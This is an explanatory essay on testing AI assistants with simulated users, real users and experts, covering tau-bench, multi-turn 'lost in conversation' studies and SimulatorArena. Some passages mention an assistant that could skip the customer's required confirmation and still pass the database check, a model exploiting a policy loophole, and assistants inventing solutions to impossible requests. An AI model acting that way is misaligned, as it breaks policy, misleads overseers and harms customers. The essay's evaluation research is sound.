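# Simulated users, real users and experts: how each finds the failures of AI assistants in specialist fields and small populations

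## What simulated users, real users and experts do in a test

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks through conversation. Airlines and shops use them to handle bookings and returns, lawyers to draft documents, and scientists to plan experiments. Nearly all of them run on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. A conversation is harder to test than a single answer because the user and the assistant each respond to what the other has just written. A fixed list of questions with reference answers misses this back-and-forth, so researchers also test assistants in whole conversations, which require someone to play the user.

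Increasingly, another language model plays the person talking to the assistant in a test. This simulated user (or user simulator) follows written instructions about who that person is and what they want. *T1-Bench* (2026), which tests service assistants that search, book and cancel for customers, uses simulated users throughout, with no person involved while it runs. The alternatives are real-user studies, in which people from the intended population use the assistant themselves, and expert-led studies, in which specialists set the tasks, use the assistant or judge its work by the standards of their field. These methods differ greatly in cost and may not find the same failures. The difference matters most in specialist fields and for groups of users so small that they barely affect an average.

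### The parts of a conversational test

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, named most of the parts of a test in an engineering post in January 2026. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. A trial is one attempt at the task, and testers run several because a model's output varies from run to run. The transcript is the complete record of a trial. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the performance. A conversational test also needs the assistant and a user, who may be a person or a model.

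*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two jobs that a simulated user can do. The simulated user can write the user's messages, and it can judge the outcome, for instance by filling in the feedback form that a customer would get afterwards. A model that does one job well may do the other badly, for example by writing believable complaints and then giving every conversation a high rating.

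A test reveals a failure only if the conversation triggers it (elicitation) and a human or automated grader detects it (recognition). Elicitation depends largely on the user's messages, and recognition depends largely on the grader.

That grader may be a person, a fixed rule or a language model. A rule works when a program can compare outcomes exactly, such as the contents of a database. For other outcomes, testers use people or an automated judge, a language model that grades the assistant's output or the conversation. The tester gives the judge a transcript and a list of criteria, and the judge returns a score or picks the better of two answers, often with a written reason.

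Zhou and colleagues used such a judge to screen their human participants' work. They gave GPT-5 each conversation with the participant's instructions and survey answers, and had it return a score from 0 to 100, with 80 as the pass mark. To check the judge, they compared its verdicts with one author's on 51 conversations. The two agreed on 43. The author had also passed 34 of the 36 conversations that the model passed, but the model rejected six that the author found acceptable. So the judge erred towards strictness, at least on conversations of this kind.

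In *Bridging HCI and AI Research for the Evaluation of Conversational SE Assistants*, a paper on assistants for software engineers, Richards and Wessel (2025) raise a different worry, that a judge will grade from the point of view of an "average user" unless its instructions describe someone else. This is because developers adjust language models with human feedback, which pulls the models towards that user's preferences. Richards and Wessel suggest giving the judge a persona, a short description of a particular user. They acknowledge that this makes the judge similar to a simulated user doing its second job.

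### One booking, with a model and then with a person

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service assistants on 165 tasks in two businesses, an online shop and an airline. The tau stands for "tool-agent-user". Each business has a database of customers and orders or reservations, a written policy that the assistant must follow, and tools, which are software functions the assistant uses to read or change the database. Each task adds an instruction for the simulated customer and an expected final state of the database. The assistant never sees the customer's instruction, and the customer sees neither the policy nor the database.

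In one airline task, the customer is Mia Li, who wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on May 20, in economy and no earlier than 11 a.m. She prefers a direct flight but will accept one stop, and wants the cheapest option. She has three bags and doesn't want insurance. She hopes to pay with two travel certificates, but if the airline takes only one, she will use the larger and put the rest on a specified credit card. The model that plays her gets these details in its instruction, along with a rule to give only the information the assistant asks for.

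The simulated customer starts by asking for a flight. The assistant asks who she is, looks up her profile, searches for flights and offers what fits. At payment, it has to refuse part of her request because the policy allows only one certificate per reservation, so she settles for the larger certificate and the card. The policy also requires the assistant to list the details and get an explicit yes before it changes the database. After the assistant books the flight, the simulated customer sends a stop signal that ends the conversation.

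A program then compares the database with the expected state: a one-stop economy trip in Mia Li's name, with three bags at no charge, no insurance, $250 paid from the certificate and $5 on the card. A full match scores one and any discrepancy scores zero. In tasks where the customer needs a piece of information, the program also checks for it in the assistant's replies. Yao and colleagues wrote the instructions so that only one final state is correct under the policy, which lets the wording of the conversation vary without affecting the score. But the check ignores how the assistant reached that state, so an assistant that booked the right flights without waiting for Mia's yes would break the policy and still pass.

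Because a company needs an assistant that works every time, Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of reliability, pass^k (read "pass hat k"). It estimates the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of k independent trials of the same task. With n trials of a task and c successes, the formula is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where the expectation is the average over tasks. An assistant that succeeds in six of eight trials has a pass^1 of 0.75 on that task, but a pass^4 of only 15/70, or about 0.21. Repetition on this scale is easy with a model in the customer's seat and expensive with people.

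Zhou and colleagues ran all 165 tasks with a total of 451 people. They illustrate the set-up with a one-way booking from New York to Seattle. Participants, who are US residents from the crowd-work platform Prolific, read the instruction and some role-playing rules in a side panel. They type one message at a time to the assistant and enter a stop command when they think the task is finished. The assistant and the database check are the same for people and simulated customers, so any difference in the results comes from who plays the customer.

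Simulated users' messages can look quite different from real users' messages. In a shop task about returning an air purifier, the assistant asked for a name and ZIP code. The human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, answered in full sentences and added that it did not remember the order number.

After the conversation, the participant fills in a survey on whether the assistant completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, how much effort its questions took, and whether the participant would use it again. One possible answer about completion is that the assistant could not do the task because of a policy and explained this clearly. Each run with a person therefore produces two results, a database match and the participant's opinion, which can conflict.

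Where they do, the database is not always right. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a university leaderboard for AI agents, lists faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Even a correct answer key can leave out a good outcome. Anthropic describes a flight booking task in τ²-bench, the 2025 successor, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy. The model failed the test as written, although its solution served the customer better. Sierra, the company that created these benchmarks, included fixes to the older tasks when it released τ³-bench in March 2026.

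The human version of the test also has a weakness, because the participants weren't really planning a trip to Seattle. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer differs from pursuing a genuine need. The participants write and react as people do, but their goals come from a script. A full real-user study would follow people booking their own trips.

### What experts do, and why they cannot stand in for laypeople

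A specialist can set the tasks, use the assistant or grade it, and the same person may do more than one of these.

Setting tasks means deciding what the test contains and what counts as a correct result. For *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, three in-house annotators who specialize in Japanese–English translation reviewed the airline and shop data. Some of the original tasks were unsolvable in Japanese because a romanized user ID or email address does not show how a customer writes their name in kanji, a problem that an English speaker could easily overlook. The team fixed these tasks by adding the full name to the customer's instruction.

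An expert who uses the assistant brings requests that come up in professional work. A lawyer who drafts a contract with an assistant built for lawyers is both an expert and a real user. An expert can also grade the finished work, looking for errors that a layperson would miss. Graders only need to recognize errors, so they don't have to take part in the conversation.

Experts who also play the layperson to save effort find it hard to put their expertise aside. A doctor playing a patient knows which symptoms matter and is likely to mention them, uses terms the assistant can act on, and will notice when the conversation goes wrong and correct it. A patient may do none of this. Yao and colleagues observe that real users in their setting do not know the company's policy. Mia Li asks to pay with two certificates because she does not know that the airline accepts only one, and her mistaken request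 is part of the test. An airline employee in her place might never make it. This reasoning is plausible, but measuring the size of the effect would take a direct comparison of experts and laypeople on the same tasks.

### Small groups and specialist detail

Two kinds of failure matter here, and they have different causes. One depends on who the user is. A niche population is a group of users too small, or too thinly represented in training data and general samples, for average results to describe it. One task in J-tau, for example, has a customer who makes mistakes in Japanese because it is not their first language. Suppose one customer in fifty writes like this and the assistant fails all of them. Its overall success rate drops by at most two percentage points, which a tester could easily mistake for noise. A general sample of 451 people would include about nine such customers.

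Language is only one such trait. A discussion group at a 2024 workshop on simulated users of search engines and similar systems listed others that stay with a person from task to task, including age, income, cultural background, disability and familiarity with technology (Breuer, Kreutz and colleagues, 2024, *Report on the Workshop on Simulations for Information Access*). Richards and Wessel use the term "inclusivity bugs" for usability faults that only certain groups of users trigger. They cite faults in programming assistants that depended on the user's experience, gender or style of interaction.

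The other sort of failure depends on the subject. Domain nuance is a detail of a field that determines whether the assistant's work is right, but that an outsider would not think to check. In τ-bench, for example, the shop allows only one exchange per order. A customer named Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. If the assistant exchanges the keyboard first, it can no longer exchange the thermostat. Yao and colleagues report a failure over this rule. Each step looks sensible unless the reader knows the rule, in which case the mistake is plain as soon as the assistant submits the first exchange. A program can catch this error because the rule is written down, but in law or science much of the comparable knowledge is in practitioners' heads.

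### Three positions

There are roughly three positions on how far language models can replace users and graders in tests. The most confident is that simulation can largely replace studies with people. Martin Mladenov of Google came close to this view for recommender systems in a keynote at the 2024 workshop. As Breuer and colleagues report it, results at Google suggested that well-calibrated simulations could at least partly replace A/B tests, the live experiments in which a company compares versions of a product on real users. The second position gives the methods different jobs. Zhou and colleagues would use simulators to compare assistants broadly and then have people complete a smaller set of tasks, and Richards and Wessel intend simulation to complement expert analysis and user studies. The strictest position is that a developer should not release an assistant until people like its eventual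 users have tried it, however well it scored with simulated users. A skeptic on the workshop's panel noted that aerospace engineers simulate turbulence at length, but passengers still get hurt because they have not fastened their seat belts. This analogy supports caution, though not the strictest position's particular rule.

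## The case for simulated users

In *User Simulation in Practice*, Gohsen, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2025) argue that a simulated user does not have to be perfect to be useful. In 2025 they organized three research competitions built around simulated users of search and debating systems. They value tests that run automatically and offline and that other researchers can repeat. They compare the simulated user to a crash test dummy because it lets developers see how a system copes with extreme behavior before real users get it. They suggest that developers might in future build the simulator first and run it after every major change, much as programmers run small automatic checks on their code.

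Simulated users also spare real people from harm, as crash test dummies do. A real person who describes chest pain to a faulty assistant may act on its advice. With a simulated patient, testers can safely use an unfinished assistant and repeat the conversation until the rare bad reply turns up. If an assistant makes a dangerous mistake in one conversation in 200, there is a 61% chance that a study of 100 conversations will miss it, while 2,000 conversations should contain about ten examples.

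Simulated users also let a tester give each system a similar conversation. In one of the competitions, the simulated user had an ordered list of questions to cover on each topic, such as how roasting affects the taste of coffee for the topic of making good coffee. Every competing system therefore faced a conversation that took roughly the same course, which would be hard to arrange with people who follow their own curiosity. The organizers used a large model, GPT-4.1, because in pilot runs models with up to seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) strayed from the topic or confused the roles of user and assistant.

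### One instruction in five pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) used this kind of control in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* to study what happens when a user explains a task bit by bit. People often start with an underspecified instruction, one that leaves out information the assistant needs. Laban and colleagues cite an earlier study in which hired participants, given a complete problem to put to a chatbot, passed on all the information only 34% of the time.

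One test item is a school math problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? Laban and colleagues split the problem into five pieces. The first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The rest add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. If the pieces arrive in this order, an assistant that answers after the fourth will reasonably say three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because Jay loses eight snowballs an hour to melting and gains only 12.

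GPT-4o proposed the pieces for each instruction. To test whether the pieces still contained the whole problem, the team combined them in a single message, both in order and shuffled. Either version had to reach at least 80% of the score on the original wording, or the team dropped the instruction. The team reviewed and edited the rest by hand.

In the conversation, a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user, with access to all the pieces and the conversation so far. At each turn it picks the piece that fits best, rewords it to fit the conversation, and reveals nothing else. When the assistant proposes a solution, another component extracts it and a task-specific check scores it. The conversation ends when a solution is right or the pieces run out. This rule helps the assistant, which can make several attempts here but gets only one when it receives the whole problem at once.

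The experiment tested every instruction in three conditions. In the full condition, the assistant gets the original problem in one message, which shows whether it can solve the problem at all. In the concatenated condition, it gets the problem cut into pieces, all in one message as a bulleted list. Scores would fall here if cutting up the problem had lost information. In the split condition, it gets one piece per turn. If an assistant succeeds in the first two conditions but fails in the third, the gradual delivery must be the cause, because the information was the same each time.

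The experiment tested 15 models on 600 instructions across six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving math problems, captioning tables, and summarizing about twenty documents with citations. Running everything ten times produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

Split scores averaged 61% of full scores, the 39% drop that Laban and colleagues report. Concatenated scores averaged 95.1% of full scores, so rewording explains little of the drop. Strong models lost about the same share of their scores as weak ones. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries.

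Two smaller experiments narrow down the cause. Because explaining a task in five or more fragments may seem unnatural, Laban and colleagues cut 31 instructions into anything from two to eight pieces. The two models they tested were already much less reliable with two pieces. They also tested translation from German, revealing two more sentences per turn, and found no drop. New sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer. Having several turns is therefore harmless in itself, but assistants do worse when later information requires them to change what they have already done.

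The simulation could also have gone wrong, for instance by the simulated user revealing only part of a piece. Laban and colleagues checked a sample of conversations by hand (200 according to the text, 100 according to a table caption). They found errors by the simulated user or the other automatic components in fewer than 5%, and errors that hurt the assistant in fewer than 2%. These errors are far too rare to explain the drop. But the check only shows that the simulated user followed its instructions, and a user who follows them perfectly may still behave unlike a person. Laban and colleagues present the simulation as a way to study assistants rather than users.

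### What ten runs of the same conversation add

An average score hides whether an assistant can never do a task or can do it only sometimes. Like the pass^k measure in τ-bench, the metrics that separate the two depend on repeated runs. If an instruction gets scores $S_1, \dots, S_N$ between 0 and 100 in $N$ runs, then

$$\overline{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

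$\overline{P}$ is the average performance, $A$ (aptitude) is the score in a good run, and $U$ (unreliability) is the difference in score between a good run and a bad one. Laban and colleagues compute all three for each instruction and then average over instructions.

They illustrate the difference with ten imaginary instructions, each run ten times. An assistant that averages 60 in the split condition might solve six instructions every time and the other four never, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it might solve nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten and the tenth never. The average is still 60, but aptitude and unreliability are both 90. A developer would want to know which assistant they have, because the second can solve nearly every instruction but none of them reliably.

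The real assistants resembled the second. Aptitude fell by 16% on average from the full to the split condition, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points. The metrics exaggerate this contrast somewhat. Four of the six tasks are scored pass or fail, and on those an assistant that succeeds in three out of ten runs of an instruction gets the same aptitude and unreliability scores as one that succeeds in seven. An assistant can therefore become much worse at these tasks without losing any measured aptitude.

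Laban and colleagues say that this much repetition would be too expensive with real users. Real users also remember earlier runs. Someone who has worked through the snowball problem once with the assistant knows that the answer is five hours and has seen where the assistant went wrong, so they may mention the melting straight away in the next run. Using a new person for each run avoids this, but then the spread in results reflects differences between people as well as random variation in the assistant's replies. A simulated user starts each run with no memory of the last. Its wording also varies a little, but testers can reduce this. With the simulated user and GPT-4o both on their least random setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 points in split conversations, against about 3 with the full instruction.

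The records also contain hints about why assistants fail. In the math and Python tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the assistant first proposed a solution in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Laban and colleagues suspect that an early guess contains assumptions that the assistant later fails to drop. But this is a correlation, and something else about those conversations might explain both the early answer and the failure.

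Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether an assistant's earlier replies cause its later failures. They replayed recorded conversations, keeping the user's messages unchanged but altering the assistant's earlier replies. They took 157 conversations on pass-or-fail tasks in which the assistant had solved the problem when given all of it at once but failed when it was split across messages. In 76 of them, replacing a single earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" turned the failure into a success. Some of these would have succeeded on a rerun without the edit, but in a check on 40 conversations with one model, the edited replays still scored about 8 points higher out of 100 than unedited ones. Earlier replies can therefore do harm, but they don't always, since blanking all of them at once raised the average over all tasks by less than 3 points and made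 the code worse. This experiment is impossible with live users, because a person who reads a different reply will write a different next message.

### The intent-mismatch reply

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that scores drop but dispute the reason. In their analysis, an assistant has to work out the user's intent $I$ from the conversation $C$ and then produce a response $R$ that carries it out:

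$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C)$$

$P(R \mid I)$ describes how the assistant responds once it knows the intent, and $P(I \mid C)$ describes how likely it is to infer each possible intent from the conversation. Good scores in the full condition show that assistants can carry out a clear request. Liu and colleagues argue that assistants misread the request in the split condition because they fill the gaps with whatever an average user would want. The simulated user makes this worse because it does not object when the assistant assumes something false. It just reveals the next piece of the request, which the assistant may take as approval.

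Their remedy is a mediator, a second model that rewrites the conversation so far as one complete request before the assistant sees it. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model derived by comparing failed conversations with the full instructions that had worked. With the mediator, GPT-4o-mini's average on four tasks rose from 53.6 to 73.9, compared with 86.9 when it received full instructions. Two newer models gained 21 and 24 points. A memory system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's average by only about 3 points, which suggests that forgetting is a minor part of the problem.

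These results support the view that assistants misread the request. They are harder to reconcile with the paper's stronger claim that larger models or better training alone cannot close the gap because the conversation lacks the necessary information. The information is missing after the first piece of the instruction, but by the last turn the user has revealed everything, and the mediator works only from the transcript and its general rules. Training also helps. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to wait until the end and then answer as it would have answered the full instruction. The method raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 44.7% to 71.7% in the split condition.

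The simulated user's passivity is a more serious problem for the case for simulation, because it may account for part of the drop. Gohsen and colleagues noticed something similar in their debating competition, where the simulated debaters mostly gave no feedback on the other side's arguments, even when these contradicted that side's own position. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than theirs, since real users may misunderstand, give up or never supply the missing detail. Liu and colleagues' argument implies that people who correct the assistant would do better. Neither experiment included people, so neither can settle whether real users would do better or worse than simulated ones.

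### Newer models and other versions of the test

Laban's team has since run the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Other groups have found drops of very different sizes. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 fell from about 91 to 48.5 on average, a worse result than GPT-4o-mini's. (They print 92.7 for the full condition, but the four task scores they list average 91.) Li and colleagues, who tested models up to GPT-5.6 Luna, measured much smaller gaps between the full and split conditions: 13.7 points for Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B.

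Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Li and colleagues included captions and summaries, on which the original experiment found low scores even with full instructions, so those scores had less room to fall. Liu and colleagues left those tasks out. Both groups reused the original instructions, and both found a drop in every model they tested. Outsiders were thus able to repeat the finding, which is one of the benefits that advocates of simulation promise.

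Researchers have also applied the test in other settings. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds the drop in questions that take several steps to answer, whether or not the assistant can look up documents. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, let the simulated user revise or redirect the request partway through, and again found substantial drops across model families. *SCB* (2026) covers assistants that converse by voice. In its results, GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% with the full instruction, 76.6% with the split one and 81.6% with the concatenated pieces. The rewording had made the problems easier for this assistant, but spreading them over several turns lowered its score by 5 points, a drop that comparing only the full and split instructions would have hidden.

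### How far simulated ratings agree with human ones

All these experiments compare an assistant with itself under different conditions. A company choosing between assistants wants to know which one people will prefer, and testing whether simulated users can predict that requires comparing them with real ones. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *SimulatorArena* and concluded that simulated users can be a practical alternative to human evaluation.

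In one study, 107 paid crowd workers held 909 conversations with nine AI assistants. In 450 conversations the assistant tutored the person on a math problem, and in 459 it helped write an email or letter, a blog post or a creative piece. Participants chose their own problem or topic, spent more than 20 minutes on a typical conversation and then rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

GPT-4o then wrote a profile of the person from each conversation. For tutoring, it listed the concepts the problem required and judged how well the person knew each one. For documents, it recorded preferences such as tone and style of sign-off. It also described how the person wrote, including grammar and use of math notation, and how they interacted, such as message length and how often they asked for clarification. Dou and colleagues decided which traits to record by having GPT-4o list the differences between real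 and simulated conversations. A simulated user with this profile held a new conversation, and an automated judge rated the assistant on the same ten-point scale.

Agreement here means Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put everything in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation depends heavily on what the ratings describe.

| Ratings compared for | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, with profile | Documents, no profile | Documents, with profile |
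|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups (assistant by difficulty or document type) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues base their conclusion on the middle row, because averaging within groups removes much of the noise in single conversations. This noise is visible in tutoring, where 34 pairs of people happened to bring the same problem to the same assistant, and in 35% of those pairs only one person reached the right answer. No simulated user could predict individual ratings closely when people differ this much, so 0.36 is weaker evidence against simulated users than it seems.

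The bottom row matters most for choosing an assistant. In tutoring, the simulated users rank the nine assistants almost as people do, with or without a profile, but in document writing they do not. One reason is that people rated seven of the nine within 0.4 points of each other, so there was little difference to detect. Only two small models, Phi-3 small and medium, were clearly worse. Pearson's correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, is 0.93 for the same nine assistants. On this evidence, the simulated users can spot a bad writing assistant but cannot put the good ones in order.

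How much the profiles help is also uncertain. In document writing, giving the simulated user only a range for message length, taken from the real person's conversation, produced a group-level correlation of 0.71, as good as the full profile. Each profile also comes from the same conversation that produced the human rating, so it may reflect how that conversation went. The traits include the person's confidence and how they expressed emotions such as frustration, and a frustrated person probably gave a low rating. A fairer test would build the profile from one conversation and predict the same person's rating of a different assistant.

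Simulated users cost much less per conversation than real ones. Dou and colleagues paid $5.33 for a human tutoring conversation and $6.50 for a document, while no version of their simulated user cost more than $0.17. At the tutoring rate, using people for the roughly 90,000 split conversations in Laban and colleagues' experiment would have cost about $480,000. Developing a simulator and checking it against people is expensive. Dou and colleagues spent around $10,000 on the human conversations and around $50,000 on model use across all their experiments. Testers save money when they reuse the simulator on new assistants, but the savings depend on its ratings staying accurate for assistants that no participant has used. Dou and colleagues later used their simulator to rate 18 assistants, including GPT-5. In document writing, 17 of them received interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10.

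Two tasks are also a narrow basis for a general alternative to human evaluation. A profile of interaction style alone worked best for tutoring, while the full profile worked best for documents. The best model to play the user also differed, with GPT-4o best for tutoring and Gemini 2.0 Flash for documents. Dou and colleagues chose these setups using the same human ratings that they report agreement with, which tends to inflate the agreement. Anyone with a third task would need new human conversations to find out which setup works there, or would need to train a simulator on real users' messages instead.

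The participants were experienced crowd workers in the United States, Britain and Australia, a general sample that provides little evidence about niche populations. Ordinary users can judge, or at least check, the assistant's work on the tasks they were given. The math problems have known answers, and the person who asked for a thank-you email knows whether it sounds right. But someone who asks for a contract may give the assistant a 9 because the draft reads well, and a simulated user that also gives it a 9 will match that rating perfectly, whether or not the contract would hold up in court.

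## The case for giving experts and real users a separate job

Since simulated users are cheap, repeatable and safe, a tester might reasonably spend the whole budget on them. The argument against doing so holds that some failures lie beyond the reach of simulation, however many conversations it runs. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A test finds a failure only if the conversation triggers it (elicitation) and a person or program notices it (recognition).
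2. A simulated user triggers only the failures that its instructions and training allow.
3. An automated judge notices only the errors that it is able to check.
4. Specialist fields make failures hard to notice, and niche populations make them hard to trigger.
5. More simulated conversations therefore cannot make up for a lack of experts and real users.

### Finding a failure takes two steps

The idea that discovery has two steps is older than AI assistants. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) observed that in software tests the user has to run into a problem and the experimenter has to notice it.

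Their data also contain a counterexample. Six of the interfaces they analyzed had no test users. Evaluators checked each one, including a bank's voice-response system, against established design principles and found problems that no user had yet run into. An expert can check an assistant in a similar way by reading its instructions. A lawyer might see at once that a contract assistant's instructions cite a repealed law.

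Inspection works less well for assistants than for voice menus, though. A voice menu offers every caller the same options, so an evaluator can check all of them. An assistant composes each reply during the conversation, so most of its behavior can't be inspected beforehand. An evaluator may find faults in the written rules by reading them, but has to talk to the assistant to find the rest.

### What simulated users leave out

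Laban and colleagues, whose simulated user revealed an instruction piece by piece, note that real users sometimes do things their simulated user does not. They misunderstand terms, give up in frustration when the system fails, or want something no assistant can deliver, such as the solution to an unsolved problem. Leaving these behaviors out suits a study of assistants rather than users, because a predictable user makes the assistant's behavior easier to isolate.

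Testers can write better instructions for simulated users, but this works best for impossible goals, less well for frustration, and least well for confusion over terms. An impossible goal is easy to write in, and τ-bench already includes customers who ask for things the policy forbids. A tester can tell the model to act frustrated and leave after two wrong answers, but must study real customers to learn whether they leave after two or after five. To create a customer who writes "cancel" and means "postpone", the tester must already suspect that some customers do this, so the simulation is unlikely to reveal confusions the tester hadn't thought of.

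A model's training also limits how well it can simulate users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing body of research in which models told to play users wrote predictable, cooperative and well-structured messages. A tester who asks a model to play a confused customer may therefore get clearer and more cooperative messages than a real confused customer would write.

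*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows how far detailed instructions can go. It builds personas from a set of 1,290 attributes and reports twelve case studies with companies. One of these tested a car assistant with 50 personas, each in two versions, one that volunteered its travel preferences and one that gave them only when asked. When the task was to cancel a stop on the route, the assistant satisfied the preferences 18 to 44 percentage points more often if the persona volunteered them, depending on which model played the user. A study with people could hardly match this control, because no two people differ in only one habit. The developer also learns from the result to check whether the assistant asks enough questions. But someone had to think of that habit before the simulation could vary it. The second premise therefore still holds in a weaker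 form. Simulated users trigger the failures that a tester can describe and a model can act out, which is considerably more than a bare prompt would suggest.

### Does simulation understate failure?

Because of these omissions, Laban and colleagues think the drop they measured is an underestimate. They may be right, but these omissions alone do not prove it, because the simulation also lacks things that would help the assistant.

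One of these is repetition. In a side experiment, the simulated user finally restated every piece of the instruction and gave the assistant a last attempt. GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 with the full instruction. Real users who see that the assistant has misunderstood may well restate their request in this way, or start again in a new chat, as Laban and colleagues advise. The simulated user in the main experiment could do neither. Laban and colleagues also concede that cutting instructions into the smallest possible pieces is "potentially adversarial", although larger pieces caused problems too. The drop in scores applies only to conversations in which the user leaves something out at first, so its effect on real use depends on how often people do that.

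Comparisons with people also show errors in both directions. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues gave τ-bench's shop tasks to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the assistant look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. In the larger experiment by Zhou and colleagues, success rates were higher with simulated users than with people.

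The three missing behaviors are better evidence about kinds of failure than about failure rates. A user who asks for something impossible tests whether the assistant admits that it has no solution or invents one. A simulation in which every task has a solution never tests this, so it can't be used to estimate how often the assistant invents solutions to impossible requests.

### What an automated judge can notice

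The premise about judges is easy to overstate, because a language model has been trained on more legal and medical text than most users have read, and it can apply an expert's checklist to thousands of transcripts. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that models given a whole medical case named a relevant condition far more often than people who consulted the same models. A judge with that knowledge could catch a missed diagnosis that the patient would not notice.

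Knowledge of this kind helps least when the judge and the assistant are missing the same facts. If an assistant cites a repealed law because its training data predate the repeal, a judge built on the same model will probably accept the citation. The judge may be good at noticing errors on average but miss nearly all of the errors that this assistant makes. A checklist or a current legal database can supply the missing facts, but only for points that an expert thought to include. The defensible version of the premise is that a judge misses errors when neither its training nor its materials contain the information needed to spot them.

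### Specialist fields and small groups

Usability research has measured how much expertise helps people recognize problems. *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) compared three groups of evaluators who inspected the same voice-response banking system. On average, a single evaluator without special training found 22% of its known problems, a usability specialist found 41%, and a "double expert", who also knew that type of interface, found 60%. A double expert working alone therefore still missed 40% of the problems on average, in a banking menu that is much simpler than a contract or a research plan.

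The fourth premise oversimplifies by pairing specialist fields with recognizing failures and small groups with eliciting them. Experts also help elicit failures, because they ask questions that would not occur to a layperson. Failures can also be harder to recognize when the users belong to a small group, because a reviewer who does not know their dialect may miss that the assistant has misread it. An assistant for Swahili-speaking nurses therefore needs testing by those nurses and review by people who know both nursing and Swahili.

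A different objection comes from work by Zhu and colleagues, which is that a simulator can play the specialist. They had 200 personas in each of four professional roles review the same patient record for a clinical trial. The simulated pharmacists prioritized medication compatibility, and the simulated molecular specialists prioritized genetic confirmation. The association between role and priority, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.928 with the persona descriptions and 0.063 without them.

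So the descriptions produced nearly all of the difference. Real professionals would probably not divide so cleanly. Most people could guess that a pharmacist worries about drug interactions, but a tester hires a real pharmacist to notice the particular interaction that everyone else overlooked. A simulated pharmacist's agreement with its job title is no evidence that it can do that. Zhu and colleagues offer such results as hypotheses to test with people.

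### How the chances multiply

Let $e$ be the probability that a session triggers a given failure, and $r$ the probability that the check notices the failure once it has occurred. A single session finds it with probability $er$. If sessions are independent, the chance of finding it at least once in $n$ sessions is

$$P = 1 - (1 - er)^n$$

Suppose a group makes up 2% of users, and a failure occurs in 5% of their sessions and never in anyone else's. A session with a randomly chosen user then has a probability of 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001, of triggering the failure.

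| Who takes part | Recognition | $er$ | Sessions | Chance of finding the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General users | Perfect | 0.001 | 300 | 26% |
| Members of the group | Perfect | 0.05 | 60 | 95% |
| Members of the group | One failure in ten | 0.005 | 60 | 26% |
| Simulated members who trigger it a tenth as often | Perfect | 0.005 | 600 | 95% |
| Anyone, if $e$ or $r$ is zero | – | 0 | Any number | 0% |

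Sixty people from the affected group are far more likely to reveal a failure than 300 from the general population, who would include only about six members of that group. A 95% chance of finding the failure would take about 3,000 sessions with general users. Recognizing the failure matters just as much, since a reviewer who notices only one failure in ten cancels the whole advantage of recruiting from the group.

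The fourth row is a serious problem for the argument's conclusion. The most expensive version of Dou and colleagues' simulated user cost 17 cents per conversation, so 600 conversations would cost about $100. If simulated users trigger a failure only rarely, a tester can make up for it by running more conversations. The conclusion holds only where $e$ or $r$ is zero, or so close to zero that no affordable number of runs would help.

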